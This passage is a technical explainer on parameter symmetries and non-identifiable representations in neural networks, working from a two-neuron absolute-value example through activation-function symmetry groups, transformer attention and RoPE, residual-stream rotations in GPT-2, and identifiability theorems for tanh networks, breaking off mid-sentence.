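# Parameter symmetry, non-identifiable representations and certification by behaviour in neural networks

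## What does it mean that a network's parameters and representations cannot be identified?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters: weights, which multiply the signals passed between units, and biases, which shift them. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit some data. In most architectures, many parameter settings compute the same function, so someone who knew the network's output for every possible input still could not work out which setting it used. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable. The values computed between input and output are also non-identifiable, because two settings with the same function can produce quite different ones.

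Non-identifiability has been known since at least 1990, when Robert Hecht-Nielsen described one case of it, the reordering of neurons within a layer. It matters more now because researchers routinely draw conclusions from the internals of trained networks. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that researchers in machine learning, psychology and neuroscience all infer a system's computation from its internal representations, although it remains unclear how much the system's function constrains those representations.

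### A network that computes the absolute value

The function relu (short for "rectified linear unit") passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one number x as its input, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and applies relu. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. With incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1), the network computes

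f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|.

The first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. For a given x, the hidden neurons produce a pair of numbers called the hidden activation, or internal representation, of x. The representation of 1 is (1, 0), and that of −1 is (0, 1).

If we multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1, the output is still exactly |x| for every x, because relu(10x) = 10 · relu(x) and the two factors cancel. But the hidden representation of the input 1 changes from (1, 0) to (10, 0).

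This network is small enough that we can list every parameter setting that computes |x|. Its two neurons have incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and outgoing weights a₁ and a₂. A neuron contributes only when its incoming weight has the same sign as x, and for each sign of x, the products a|w| of the contributing neurons must sum to 1. Each sign needs at least one neuron and there are only two, so one incoming weight is positive, the other is negative, and a₁|w₁| = a₂|w₂| = 1. The sizes |w₁| and |w₂| can be any positive numbers. The solutions therefore form two separate two-dimensional surfaces in the four-dimensional parameter space, one for each choice of which neuron responds to positive inputs.

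### Fibres, orbits and invariants

The realisation map takes each parameter setting to the input-output function it computes. The fibre of a function is the set of all settings that the map sends to it, so the two surfaces together are the fibre of |x|. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses this map to connect parameter redundancy with the symmetries that cause it.

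A parameter symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the network's output the same for every input, such as the rescaling by 10 and 0.1. Physicists would call this a "gauge symmetry", and some papers use that term, including *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026), which treats this same neuron-by-neuron rescaling. Symmetries usually form groups. A set of changes is a group if making any two in a row gives another change in the set, the set includes making no change, and every change in the set can be undone by a change in the set. Positive rescalings form a group. For example, a factor of 10 followed by a factor of one half is a factor of 5, and a factor of one tenth undoes a factor of 10. Swapping the two neurons along with their weights is another symmetry, and attention layers in transformers have symmetries of their own.

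The orbit of a setting is the set of all settings that a stated family of symmetries can reach from it. An orbit always lies inside a fibre but may be smaller than it. From the original absolute-value network, rescaling alone reaches every point of one surface and none of the other, while rescaling and swapping together reach the whole fibre. If both outgoing weights are zero, however, the network computes the zero function whatever the incoming weights are. Settings with incoming weights (1, −1) and (1, 1) then lie in the same fibre, but positive rescaling and swapping cannot turn one into the other, because neither operation changes the number of negative weights.

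Treating each orbit as a single point gives a new space, called the quotient. Working in it requires invariants, which are quantities that take the same value everywhere on an orbit. For rescaling, the product a·w of a neuron's two weights is an invariant, because the factor on one cancels the factor on the other. But different orbits can have the same product. A neuron with w = 1 and a = 1 computes relu(x), and a neuron with w = −1 and a = −1 computes −relu(−x), yet both have product 1. When w is not zero, the product and the sign of w together distinguish the orbits, because two neurons that match on both differ only by a positive rescaling. An invariant, or set of invariants, that takes different values on different orbits is called complete.

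### Symmetry of the data is something else

Much of the machine learning literature uses "symmetry" for a property of the data. For example, rotating a photograph of a cat by ten degrees doesn't change what it shows, so a good classifier should give both versions the same label. A parameter symmetry changes the network's parameters instead of its input.

The absolute-value network has both. Its data symmetry, |−x| = |x|, is a property of the function, so it holds for every setting in the fibre. How the symmetry appears inside the network depends on the setting. In the original setting, flipping the sign of the input swaps the two hidden activations, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). In the rescaled setting, (10, 0) becomes (0, 1), which is no longer a simple swap, although the function has the same symmetry.

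The two notions overlap in one case, which can be misleading. Flipping the sign of the input has the same effect as flipping the signs of both incoming weights. For the absolute-value network, that change of weights preserves the function because |x| is even. But if the outgoing weights are (1, 0) instead, the network computes relu(x), and the same flip turns it into relu(−x). Rescaling preserves whatever function the network computes. Zhao and colleagues require this in their strict definition, under which the output must stay the same for all inputs and all parameter settings.

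### Four things one might want to identify

A statistical model's parameters determine a probability distribution over the data, and they are identifiable when different parameter values always give different distributions. Suppose we draw a network's inputs from some distribution and observe each input with its output. The parameters affect the distribution of these pairs only through the function the network computes. Two different parameter settings in the same fibre compute the same function, so they give the same distribution, and the parameters are therefore not identifiable.

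*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a more flexible definition, which separates what one observes from what one wants to learn, the target. The target is identifiable if any two possibilities that agree on the observation also agree on the target. When the observation is the network's function, known on every input, "identify" can mean four different things, depending on the target.

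1. *The parameters themselves.* In the absolute-value network the target is the list (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂). Knowing that the function is |x| leaves two surfaces' worth of answers.
2. *The parameters up to a group.* The target is now the orbit. For |x| in this architecture, with rescaling and swapping as the group, the function does determine the answer, because the orbit fills the fibre.
3. *A representation, or some property of it.* The target is the hidden activation that a given input produces. The function does not determine whether 1 goes to (1, 0) or to (10, 0). It does determine that exactly one hidden neuron is active at x = 1, because this is true all over the fibre.
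4. *The function.* When the observation is the whole function there is nothing left to find out. In practice nobody observes a function on every input, and the work lies in getting from a finite list of observations to a claim about all of them.

These senses are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses the same word for several of them. The theorems in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) concern identifiability modulo permutation and positive scaling, which is the second sense, so they do not contradict what is said above, although the title seems to. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) states explicitly that one identifies the equivalence class of the parameters under these operations.

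Identifiability in the second sense does not imply identifiability in the third. Even if we know the orbit of the absolute-value network exactly, and which neuron comes first, we know only that the representation of 1 is (c, 0) for some positive c. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the general rule for the third sense, which is that the function determines a property of the representation exactly when the property is constant over all the admissible ways of producing that function. The result therefore depends on which networks are admissible. Every two-neuron network for |x| has exactly one active neuron at x = 1, but adding a third hidden neuron that computes relu(2x) and has outgoing weight zero gives a network for the same function with two. If three-neuron networks are admissible, the function no longer determines the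 number of active neurons.

### Ambiguity that more data removes, and ambiguity that it does not

If an unknown network returns 2, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, it could be computing |x| or max(1, |x|), which a relu network with biases can also compute. A query at x = 0 would distinguish the two, since |x| gives 0 there and max(1, |x|) gives 1. This is the ordinary uncertainty of a finite sample, and more data reduces it. But no query can distinguish incoming weights (1, −1) from incoming weights (10, −1) when the outgoing weights compensate, because both networks then compute the same function.

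Econometricians have long separated the variability of finite samples from the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations. Basse and Bojinov trace the term "identifiability" to Tjalling Koopmans, who drew this distinction in 1949. Lewbel (2018) notes in *The Identification Zoo* that if a quantity is not identified, we cannot hope for a consistent estimator of it, meaning an estimator that converges to the right value as the sample grows. Because w₁ is not identified, averaging over more inputs will never reveal it.

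Lewbel also concedes that the definition is somewhat circular, because one has to assume that something is knowable from unlimited data before asking what follows from it. This assumption matters for networks. If every input is positive, the second neuron of the absolute-value network never fires, so its outgoing weight could be 1, 7 or −300 without affecting the observations. No number of positive inputs can determine that weight, though a single negative input would. So "no amount of data" always means no amount of a stated kind of data. When the data are the outputs on all possible inputs, the parameters that remain possible form the fibre.

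The weights themselves are another kind of data, and a researcher who has the weight file knows exactly which parameter setting the network uses.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Non-identifiability matters even when the parameters are known. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, researchers can inspect the weights and activations directly. But a fact about those parameters may describe either the network's computation or just the setting that training happened to end on.

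In the small network, rescaling changes which input has the representation nearest to that of −1. In the original setting, the inputs −1, 0.5 and −3 have the representations (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0, 3). The representation of −1 is about 1.1 away from that of 0.5 and 2 away from that of −3, so 0.5 is nearer. In the rescaled setting, the representation of 0.5 moves to (5, 0), its distance from that of −1 grows to about 5.1, and −3 is now nearer. An analyst who reported that the network "treats −1 as more like 0.5 than like −3" would be reporting an effect of the choice of scale. Claims that one neuron responds more strongly than another also depend on that choice, as do many of the scores researchers use to compare whole layers, including some built on matrices of inner products.

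*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a statistician's notebook, applies the point to single neurons. Suppose unit 37 of a network responds to one particular grandmother's face. If completely equivalent networks exist in which no single unit does so, then finding the feature in one unit was luck, probably due to how the optimiser was initialised. The notebook is openly speculative about how far such symmetries extend in nonlinear networks. The finding about unit 37 would still be true of that network, which may be all that someone who wants to edit it needs, but concluding that this is how the function works requires a further argument. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes describing networks in a form that does not change under such reparameterisations.

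In a short single-author preprint, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix D, and multiplied the weights of the final linear layer by the inverse of D. Every prediction stayed the same, and the raw outputs moved by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error. The cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The two lists had an average Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all distinct members) of 0.72. Cain describes this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, which seems too high, because two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.72 share about 8.4 members, so about one neighbour in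 six was new. A small image network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs gave a similar overlap and a smaller change in cosine similarity, 0.05.

The sizes of these effects depend on the matrix. A pure rotation would have changed no cosines, and a more lopsided D would distort them more. Cain concludes that representations are defined only up to invertible linear maps, but this allows too many maps for a relu layer whose architecture is fixed. Rotating the hidden vectors of the absolute-value network by 45 degrees moves the representation of −1 from (0, 1) to about (−0.71, 0.71). A relu neuron never outputs a negative number, so no choice of w₁ and w₂ produces that vector. Producing it requires an extra linear step after the relu, which makes a different kind of network with the same function. Rescaling and swapping stay within the original architecture, but most invertible matrices do not.

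## Which changes of the weights leave the function unchanged?

Whether an architecture allows a given invertible change of its hidden vectors depends on what is between consecutive weight matrices. This can be nothing, an activation function such as ReLU, the softmax inside attention, or a normalisation layer.

### Neurons and activation functions

Two layers with no activation function between them compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ by AW₁, b₁ by Ab₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because A⁻¹ and A cancel. The invertible n × n matrices form the general linear group, GL(n), which has n² dimensions. A hidden layer of n linear units therefore has up to n² independent directions in which we can move the weights without changing the function. These are called flat directions, because the training loss doesn't change along them either.

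Now suppose each hidden unit applies an activation function σ. We need a matrix B with σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z, so that the next layer can cancel B by using W₂B⁻¹. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of invertible A for which an invertible B exists the intertwiner group of σ. Setting z to each unit vector in turn (a single 1, zeros elsewhere) gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where σ acts on every entry of a matrix and I is the identity matrix, so B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹ whenever σ(I) is invertible.

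Godfrey and colleagues computed the group for seven activation functions. The table also includes tanh, from the survey by Zhao and colleagues. Leaky relu multiplies negative numbers by a fixed slope instead of replacing them with zero. GELU is a smooth function similar to relu and is common in transformers.

| Activation σ | Allowed A | Resulting B |
|---|---|---|
| none (σ(z) = z) | any invertible matrix | A |
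| relu, leaky relu (slope not 1) | reorder neurons, multiply each by a positive number | A |
| tanh | reorder neurons, flip signs | A |
| sigmoid, GELU | reorder neurons | A |
| Gaussian, exp(−z²/2) up to a constant | reorder neurons, flip signs | A without its signs |
| power z^d, d ≥ 2 | reorder neurons, multiply each by a non-zero number | A with every entry raised to the power d |

The n neurons in a layer can be reordered in n! ways without changing the function, which gives 3,628,800 orderings for ten neurons. With tanh, each neuron's sign can also be flipped, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and negating its outgoing weights cancels the minus sign. This multiplies the number of equivalent settings by 2ⁿ. Reorderings and sign flips produce separate copies of a parameter setting, with no path of equivalent settings between them. ReLU's positive scalings do form such paths, with one flat direction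 per neuron.

Three choices of input are enough to show why relu allows nothing else. Suppose relu(Az) = B relu(z) for every z.

1. If z is the unit vector for neuron j, column j of B must equal relu of column j of A.
2. If z is minus that unit vector, the right-hand side is zero. So A has no negative entries, and therefore B = A.
3. If z is the unit vector for neuron i minus the one for neuron j, the right-hand side is column i of A, and the left-hand side is relu(column i − column j). For non-negative entries p and q, max(0, p − q) = p only when p or q is zero.

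Each row of A therefore has at most one non-zero entry, and since A is invertible, each row and each column has exactly one. Such a matrix reorders the neurons and multiplies each one by a positive number. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (1, 0) changes the absolute-value network's incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−10, 1) and its outgoing weights from (1, 1) to (0.1, 1). The network still computes |x|, since 0.1 · relu(−10x) + relu(x) = |x|.

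The definition requires B to be linear, so it misses symmetries that also add a constant. For example, the sigmoid function satisfies σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), so we can flip the signs of a sigmoid neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight a if we add the original a to the next layer's bias. The function stays the same on every input, although the table lists only reorderings for sigmoid neurons.

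In a deeper network, each hidden layer i has its own matrix Aᵢ. The layer's new weights are AᵢWᵢBᵢ₋₁⁻¹ and its new bias is Aᵢbᵢ. Godfrey and colleagues prove that these changes preserve the network's output and multiply the activations of layer i by Bᵢ. So the activation function limits both the weight changes and how they can alter the hidden representations.

Some components allow us to change their weights without adjusting later weights to compensate. Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number has no effect. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, gives the same output if we add a constant to every score, so we can add the same vector to every row of the weight matrix that produces the scores.

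### Privileged bases

A basis of the hidden space is privileged when the architecture singles it out. In a linear network, the symmetry group GL(n) can turn any basis into any other, so nothing distinguishes the axes that correspond to single neurons. An elementwise nonlinearity singles out these axes because it acts on each coordinate separately, and most changes of basis made before it cannot be undone by a linear map after it.

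For relu, Godfrey and colleagues prove that the intertwiner group consists of exactly those invertible matrices that map the set of positive coordinate axes to itself. They also prove that if every matrix in the group maps some finite set of rays from the origin to itself, each ray in the set lies along a coordinate axis, in the positive or negative direction. So someone who knew only the group could work out which directions are neurons. The second result depends on relu's scaling freedom, because reorderings alone also preserve the ray through (1, 1, …, 1), which does not lie along an axis.

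Godfrey and colleagues tested whether training puts meaningful features on those axes, which the group theory doesn't determine. They used network dissection, which counts how many units in a layer respond to a concept from a fixed list. They applied it to three image classifiers trained on ImageNet: a standard ResNet-50, which applies relu to the output of each residual block (a group of layers whose input is added to its output); the same network without that relu; and a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. They counted these units before and after rotating the block outputs by increasing amounts.

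Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the standard ResNet-50 and increased it in the ConvNeXt, while the number stayed level in the modified ResNet-50. This fits the idea that ReLU makes single neurons special. But the two networks without the final ReLU started with far fewer interpretable units, so their counts had less room to fall.

### How much of the difference between trained networks do these symmetries explain?

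Two networks trained from different random starting points usually have different hidden activations. Some of that difference could be a reordering and rescaling of the same neurons. Godfrey and colleagues examined this on the CIFAR-10 photographs, mostly with a small five-layer convolutional network, whose channels play the role of neurons.

The first experiment tested whether a real network can recover from an allowed change. It transformed one layer's weights before the ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs (passes over the data). The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation was a random reordering and positive rescaling than when it was a random rotation. The theory predicts this because the next layer can exactly undo a reordering and positive rescaling, but can almost never do so for a random rotation.

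The harder test was stitching, which joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another through a small connecting layer and trains only that layer. If the combined network classifies well, the type of transformation used in the connecting layer can translate between the two representations. Over 32 pairs of networks with about 91.3% accuracy, a connecting layer that could use any affine map (a matrix plus a shift) nearly matched the originals. A layer that could only reorder and rescale channels lost more accuracy, but stayed within ten percentage points at all but one of the relu layers. It also did significantly better than low-rank matrices, even though these have more adjustable numbers. With n channels, a rank-one matrix has 2n − 1, while the reorder-and-rescale layer has n scales and a choice of order.

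Reordering and rescaling explain much of the difference between independently trained networks. The remaining difference indicates that the networks are not relabelled copies of each other. Earlier neuron-matching studies also found this.

Direct comparisons of the activations agree. One of the paper's similarity scores rescales each channel to unit length, looks for the best reordering, and gives 1 for a perfect match. At four depths it averaged 0.62, 0.51, 0.44 and 0.49. The corresponding score with rotations instead of reorderings gave 0.77, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.58. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that these scores passed only basic sanity checks. Their theory also leaves out weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that favours some scales over others among equivalent settings.

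### Attention heads

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, the pieces of text the model reads. It has several heads, each with four weight matrices. In the usual notation tokens are row vectors. A head turns token m into a query x_m W_Q and token n into a key x_n W_K, both of length d_k, and their inner product measures how much m should attend to n:

score(m, n) = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ / √d_k.

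Softmax turns each token's scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these attention weights to average the values x_n W_V and multiplies the result by its output matrix W_O.

Let A be any invertible d_k × d_k matrix. Replace W_Q by W_Q A and W_K by W_K A⁻ᵀ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The product in the score becomes

W_Q A (W_K A⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

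so every score stays the same. The values, of length d_v, allow a second change. Replacing W_V by W_V N and W_O by N⁻¹W_O, for any invertible d_v × d_v matrix N, leaves W_V W_O as it was. Finally, the layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads doesn't matter.

Queries, keys and values have no privileged basis here, because no elementwise nonlinearity separates W_Q from W_K or W_V from W_O. Each pair behaves like two adjacent linear layers. A claim that a head's seventeenth query coordinate represents plural nouns, for example, depends on a choice of basis that the function doesn't determine.

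Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that attention has no further symmetries in the generic case. For a layer with h heads, their group is

(GL(d_k)^h × GL(d_v)^h) ⋊ S_h,

where S_h is the group of reorderings of the heads, and the symbol ⋊ records that a reordering also carries the heads' matrices along with it. Their conditions are that the projection matrices have full column rank and that the layer satisfies a property they call "head-wise attention controllability".

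An earlier theorem shows why some such conditions are necessary. In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2025) derive the same group for a single attention layer. They assume that d_k and d_v are no larger than the token vectors' dimension, that the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O have the highest rank their sizes allow, and that no two heads share the same W_Q W_Kᵀ. Two heads that shared it would attend identically, so only the sum of their W_V W_O products would matter. We could then move part of one head's product to the other without changing the function, and this change is not in the group. If a column of W_Q were zero, the matching column of W_K could be anything. Randomly initialised weights almost surely avoid both cases, but trained weights may still come close to them.

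Wang and Wang also tested the symmetries on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations in the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, which confirms the algebra, and the transformations they tried outside the group caused large errors. Those errors are weaker evidence that the group is maximal, because a few failures don't rule out other symmetries outside it, so that claim rests on the proof.

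### Word order can reduce the symmetry

Attention as described so far doesn't account for word order, so transformers add information about position. The original transformer adds a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token before attention. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this addition leaves the symmetry group unchanged, because it only shifts the inputs and the set of possible inputs stays the same.

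Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which LLaMA, Qwen and many other recent models use, does change the group. It splits the d_k coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with position, at a different rate for each pair. The score for tokens at distance r then contains W_Q R_r W_Kᵀ, where R_r is the combined rotation. After the change of basis this becomes W_Q A R_r A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, so A cancels only if it commutes with R_r for every r. The matrices that do so rotate and scale each pair separately. If we treat a pair as one complex number, A multiplies it by a non-zero complex number, so the query-key part of the group has d_k dimensions instead of d_k². The value-output part is unaffected. Wang and Wang, and Tran and colleagues in the 2026 paper, both prove that this smaller group is the whole symmetry group under their conditions.

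Tran and colleagues conclude that attention with RoPE can represent strictly more functions than ordinary attention, and suggest this as a reason for its popularity. RoPE attention has the same number of parameters and fewer flat directions, so its family of functions does have a higher dimension. But that alone doesn't show that the family contains every function ordinary attention can compute.

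### Counting flat directions in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads, with d_k = d_v = 64. Each head has 64² flat directions for its queries and keys and another 64² for its values and output. The total is

2 × 64² × 144 = 1,179,648,

or about 1% of the parameters. With RoPE, a model of this shape would have 144 × (64 + 64²) = 599,040.

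GPT-2's attention also has biases. The biases b_Q, b_K and b_V, which are added to the queries, keys and values, have to change with the weights and become b_Q A, b_K A⁻ᵀ and b_V N. The bias added after W_O stays the same, like b₂ in the linear example.

The biases add more flat directions. The key bias adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query, which doesn't change the softmax output, so GPT-2's key biases can take any values without changing the function. The value bias adds a constant vector to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1, so adjusting the output bias can cancel any change in the value bias. The key and value biases each give 64 flat directions per head, for a total of 18,432 across the model. The group in Wang and Wang's theorem doesn't include these shifts, so 1,179,648 is an undercount for GPT-2 once we include the biases.

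The feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention, use GELU. By the table above, each one's 3,072 hidden neurons can be reordered but not rescaled.

### Rotating the residual stream

The vector that represents a token passes through a transformer along the residual stream. Each attention or feed-forward layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. In GPT-2 small, the vector has 768 coordinates.

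If the layers read the stream without normalising it first, we could change its basis with any invertible matrix M. We would multiply by M everything written to the stream, starting with the token embeddings, and apply M⁻¹ before every matrix that reads from it. All layers would have to use the same M, since each layer adds its output to the existing vector. But transformers normalise the vector before each read, and this restricts M.

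GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) observes that the first two steps commute with any rotation that leaves the vector (1, 1, …, 1) fixed, because such a rotation changes neither the mean nor the standard deviation. These rotations form a group of dimension 767 × 766 / 2 = 293,761. Adding the 1,179,648 directions inside the heads gives van Nierop's total of 1,473,409 for GPT-2.

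However, this derivation leaves out the learned scale and shift. The shift can rotate along with everything else, but the scale is an obstacle because stretching individual coordinates and then rotating is generally different from rotating and then stretching. If the next weight matrix is free to absorb the scale, we can set every scale to 1, multiply the rows of that matrix to compensate, and then rotate. Neither absorbing the scale nor rotating changes the function, so the rotated network is in the same fibre.

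In GPT-2, this fails at one point, the final scales. The model uses the same matrix to embed tokens at the start and to score them at the end, so that matrix cannot absorb the final scales without also changing the embeddings. van Nierop avoids the problem by considering only the stack of layers and applying the rotation directly to the vectors that enter and leave it. The rotation symmetry generally fails for the complete model when the final scales are unequal.

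RMSNorm, which LLaMA uses, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it allows any rotation of the stream once its scales are folded into the next weights. Batch normalisation generally doesn't allow rotation, because it uses separate statistics for each coordinate. A ReLU applied to the stream itself, as in the standard ResNet-50, also generally prevents it.

Reordering the stream's coordinates is always possible as long as the learned scales and shifts move with them. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) include this in a symmetry group for complete language models. The group combines one reordering of the stream, shared by every layer, with the head symmetries and the reorderings of feed-forward neurons. It also includes reorderings of the vocabulary, but these preserve the function only if we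 relabel the tokens, so they are not strictly parameter symmetries. They state that the group is not maximal, since it leaves out the rescaling of normalisation layers, among other things. They designed it for networks that take another network's weights as input and predict facts about that network. When predicting the mixture of texts a model was trained on, their method had 25% lower error (KL divergence) than earlier graph-based methods.

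Wang and Wang's theorem includes none of these changes to the stream, although it is presented in the title as a complete characterisation. Their group for a full model is a product of separate groups, one per layer, whereas a rotation of the stream has to change all layers together. In a companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026), they call the symmetries "head-wise" and note that they don't change the feed-forward weights, which a rotation of the stream would change. The maximality result therefore makes sense only as a statement about attention heads, with the basis of the stream held fixed.

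### Finding symmetries automatically

Everyone cited so far derived the symmetries by hand, one architecture at a time. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, train a second network to find them. It takes a parameter setting of the original network and a group element, and returns a new setting. The training objective penalises changes in the output of the original network, and any difference between applying two group elements in turn and applying their product. Further terms stop the second network from learning to leave every setting unchanged. On a small linear network and a small relu network, the method recovered the known changes of basis and positive rescalings.

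Most of the paper concerns a weaker kind of symmetry, which preserves the outputs only on a fixed batch of inputs. In the absolute-value network, suppose the batch is the single input x = 1. Changing the second neuron's incoming weight from −1 to 2 makes it contribute 2 to the output, and changing the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to −1 compensates. The output at x = 1 is still 1, but at x = −1 it is 0 instead of 1, so the new weights are outside the fibre of |x|.

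The same idea works for any batch of k inputs if the hidden layer has more than k neurons. We can change one neuron freely and use k others to compensate. To keep the k outputs fixed, the compensating neurons' outgoing weights must solve k linear equations, which have a unique solution if the matrix of those neurons' activations on the batch is invertible. Zhao, Walters and colleagues also prove a partial converse for smooth activations. Under some technical conditions, any change that preserves the batch's outputs and can be reached continuously through other such changes breaks up into finitely many steps that each alter at most k + 1 neurons. The search can therefore work on a few neurons at a time, which makes it feasible in large models.

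In Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, a transformation learned for a fixed passage of 16 tokens changed one feed-forward neuron's incoming weights and the outgoing weights of the compensating neurons. The selected weights moved by a median of only 0.069%. The model's outputs on the passage changed about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. Without the compensation, the change in outputs was 49 times larger. In a small sigmoid network, where the weights moved by 12%, the outputs changed much more on new inputs than on the original input.

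## Do the known symmetries account for every network with the same function?

For the two-neuron network that computes |x|, rescaling and reordering reach every parameter setting with that function. With three hidden neurons they don't. Two neurons can share the work on positive inputs, for example as

|x| = 0.3 relu(x) + 0.7 relu(x) + relu(−x),

or they can share it equally, with 0.5 each. Rescaling and reordering preserve the list of products a|w|, apart from its order. They can't turn the products 0.3, 0.7 and 1 into 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the two settings are in the same fibre but on different orbits.

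The concentration of the response to positive inputs can be measured by the largest a|w| among the neurons that respond to them. This is 0.7 for one setting and 0.5 for the other, so the function doesn't determine it, even though it is constant on each orbit. Invariance under the known symmetries guarantees that a quantity is a property of the function only when the orbit fills the fibre. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which it does.

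### Irreducible tanh networks

Héctor Sussmann proved such a theorem in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, which compute

f(x) = Σ aᵢ tanh(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + s.

Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, restate his definition. A network is irreducible if it meets three conditions:

1. No neuron's incoming weights are all zero. Such a neuron would be constant, and the output bias s could replace it.
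2. No two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, even after flipping all the signs of one of them. Such neurons could merge into one.
3. No neuron's outgoing weights are all zero.

If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of neurons and differ only by reordering and sign flips. The fibre of an irreducible network with n neurons therefore has exactly 2ⁿ · n! points, which is 48 for three neurons. A reducible network with n neurons can't be in this fibre, because a network with fewer neurons could compute its function.

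Outside these conditions, the fibre is larger than the orbit. If two neurons are duplicates, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function. If that sum is zero, the neurons cancel, and their shared incoming weights can also take any value.

Bioli and colleagues prove that the functions computed by irreducible networks with n neurons form a smooth manifold. Its dimension equals the number of parameters, so no direction in parameter space leaves the function unchanged. With one input and one output, the manifold has n + 1 separate pieces, one for each possible number of neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights have the same sign. A path between pieces would have to take some weight through zero, where the network becomes reducible. With more inputs or outputs, a weight vector can reverse direction without passing through zero, so the manifold is connected.

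### Why the neurons must match

Suppose two irreducible networks compute the same function. If we mark the second network's parameters with a prime and subtract, we get

Σ aᵢ tanh(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) − Σ a′ⱼ tanh(w′ⱼ·x + b′ⱼ) + s − s′ = 0

for every x. The proof uses the fact that tanh neurons satisfying the first two conditions are linearly independent of each other and of the constant function. In other words, a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if every coefficient is zero.

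1. Take a neuron of the first network and suppose no neuron of the second has the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. After we merge the neurons that do match, this one is still in the sum with its own coefficient aᵢ, which isn't zero. That contradicts linear independence, so the neuron must have a match.
2. The match is unique, because no two neurons of the second network agree up to sign. The same argument with the networks exchanged gives every neuron of the second network a match in the first, so the two have equally many neurons.
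3. Merging a matched pair leaves the coefficient aᵢ − a′ⱼ, or aᵢ + a′ⱼ if their signs are opposite. This must be zero, so the outgoing weights also match up to the same sign. What remains is s = s′.

For a single input x, we can show linear independence by letting x be complex. The function tanh(z) becomes infinite at z = iπ/2 plus any integer multiple of iπ. A neuron tanh(wx + b) therefore becomes infinite at points directly above −b/w on the real line, the lowest at height π/(2|w|). We start with the neuron that has the largest |w| and look at its lowest such point. If another neuron is also infinite there, it has the same −b/w, and its |w| is an odd multiple of the first neuron's. Since the first neuron's |w| is the largest, the two values must be equal, so the neurons are the same up to sign, which we have excluded. No other term in the sum can therefore cancel the infinity, and this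 neuron's coefficient must be zero. Removing the neuron and repeating the argument shows that the other coefficients are also zero. With several inputs, the same argument works along a line in a suitable direction.

The argument also shows that two tanh networks that agree on even one small region agree everywhere. This fails for relu networks, because |x| and relu(x) agree for all positive x but differ for negative x.

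### Networks that compute zero

Charles Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks in 1994, but only under genericity conditions on the architecture, weights and biases. In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020), Vlačić and Bölcskei removed those conditions and also covered other activation functions.

Their starting point is that subtracting two equal networks gives a network that computes zero. For tanh, the simplest one is tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, which is the sign-flip symmetry written differently. Clipped relu, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), has a more troublesome identity:

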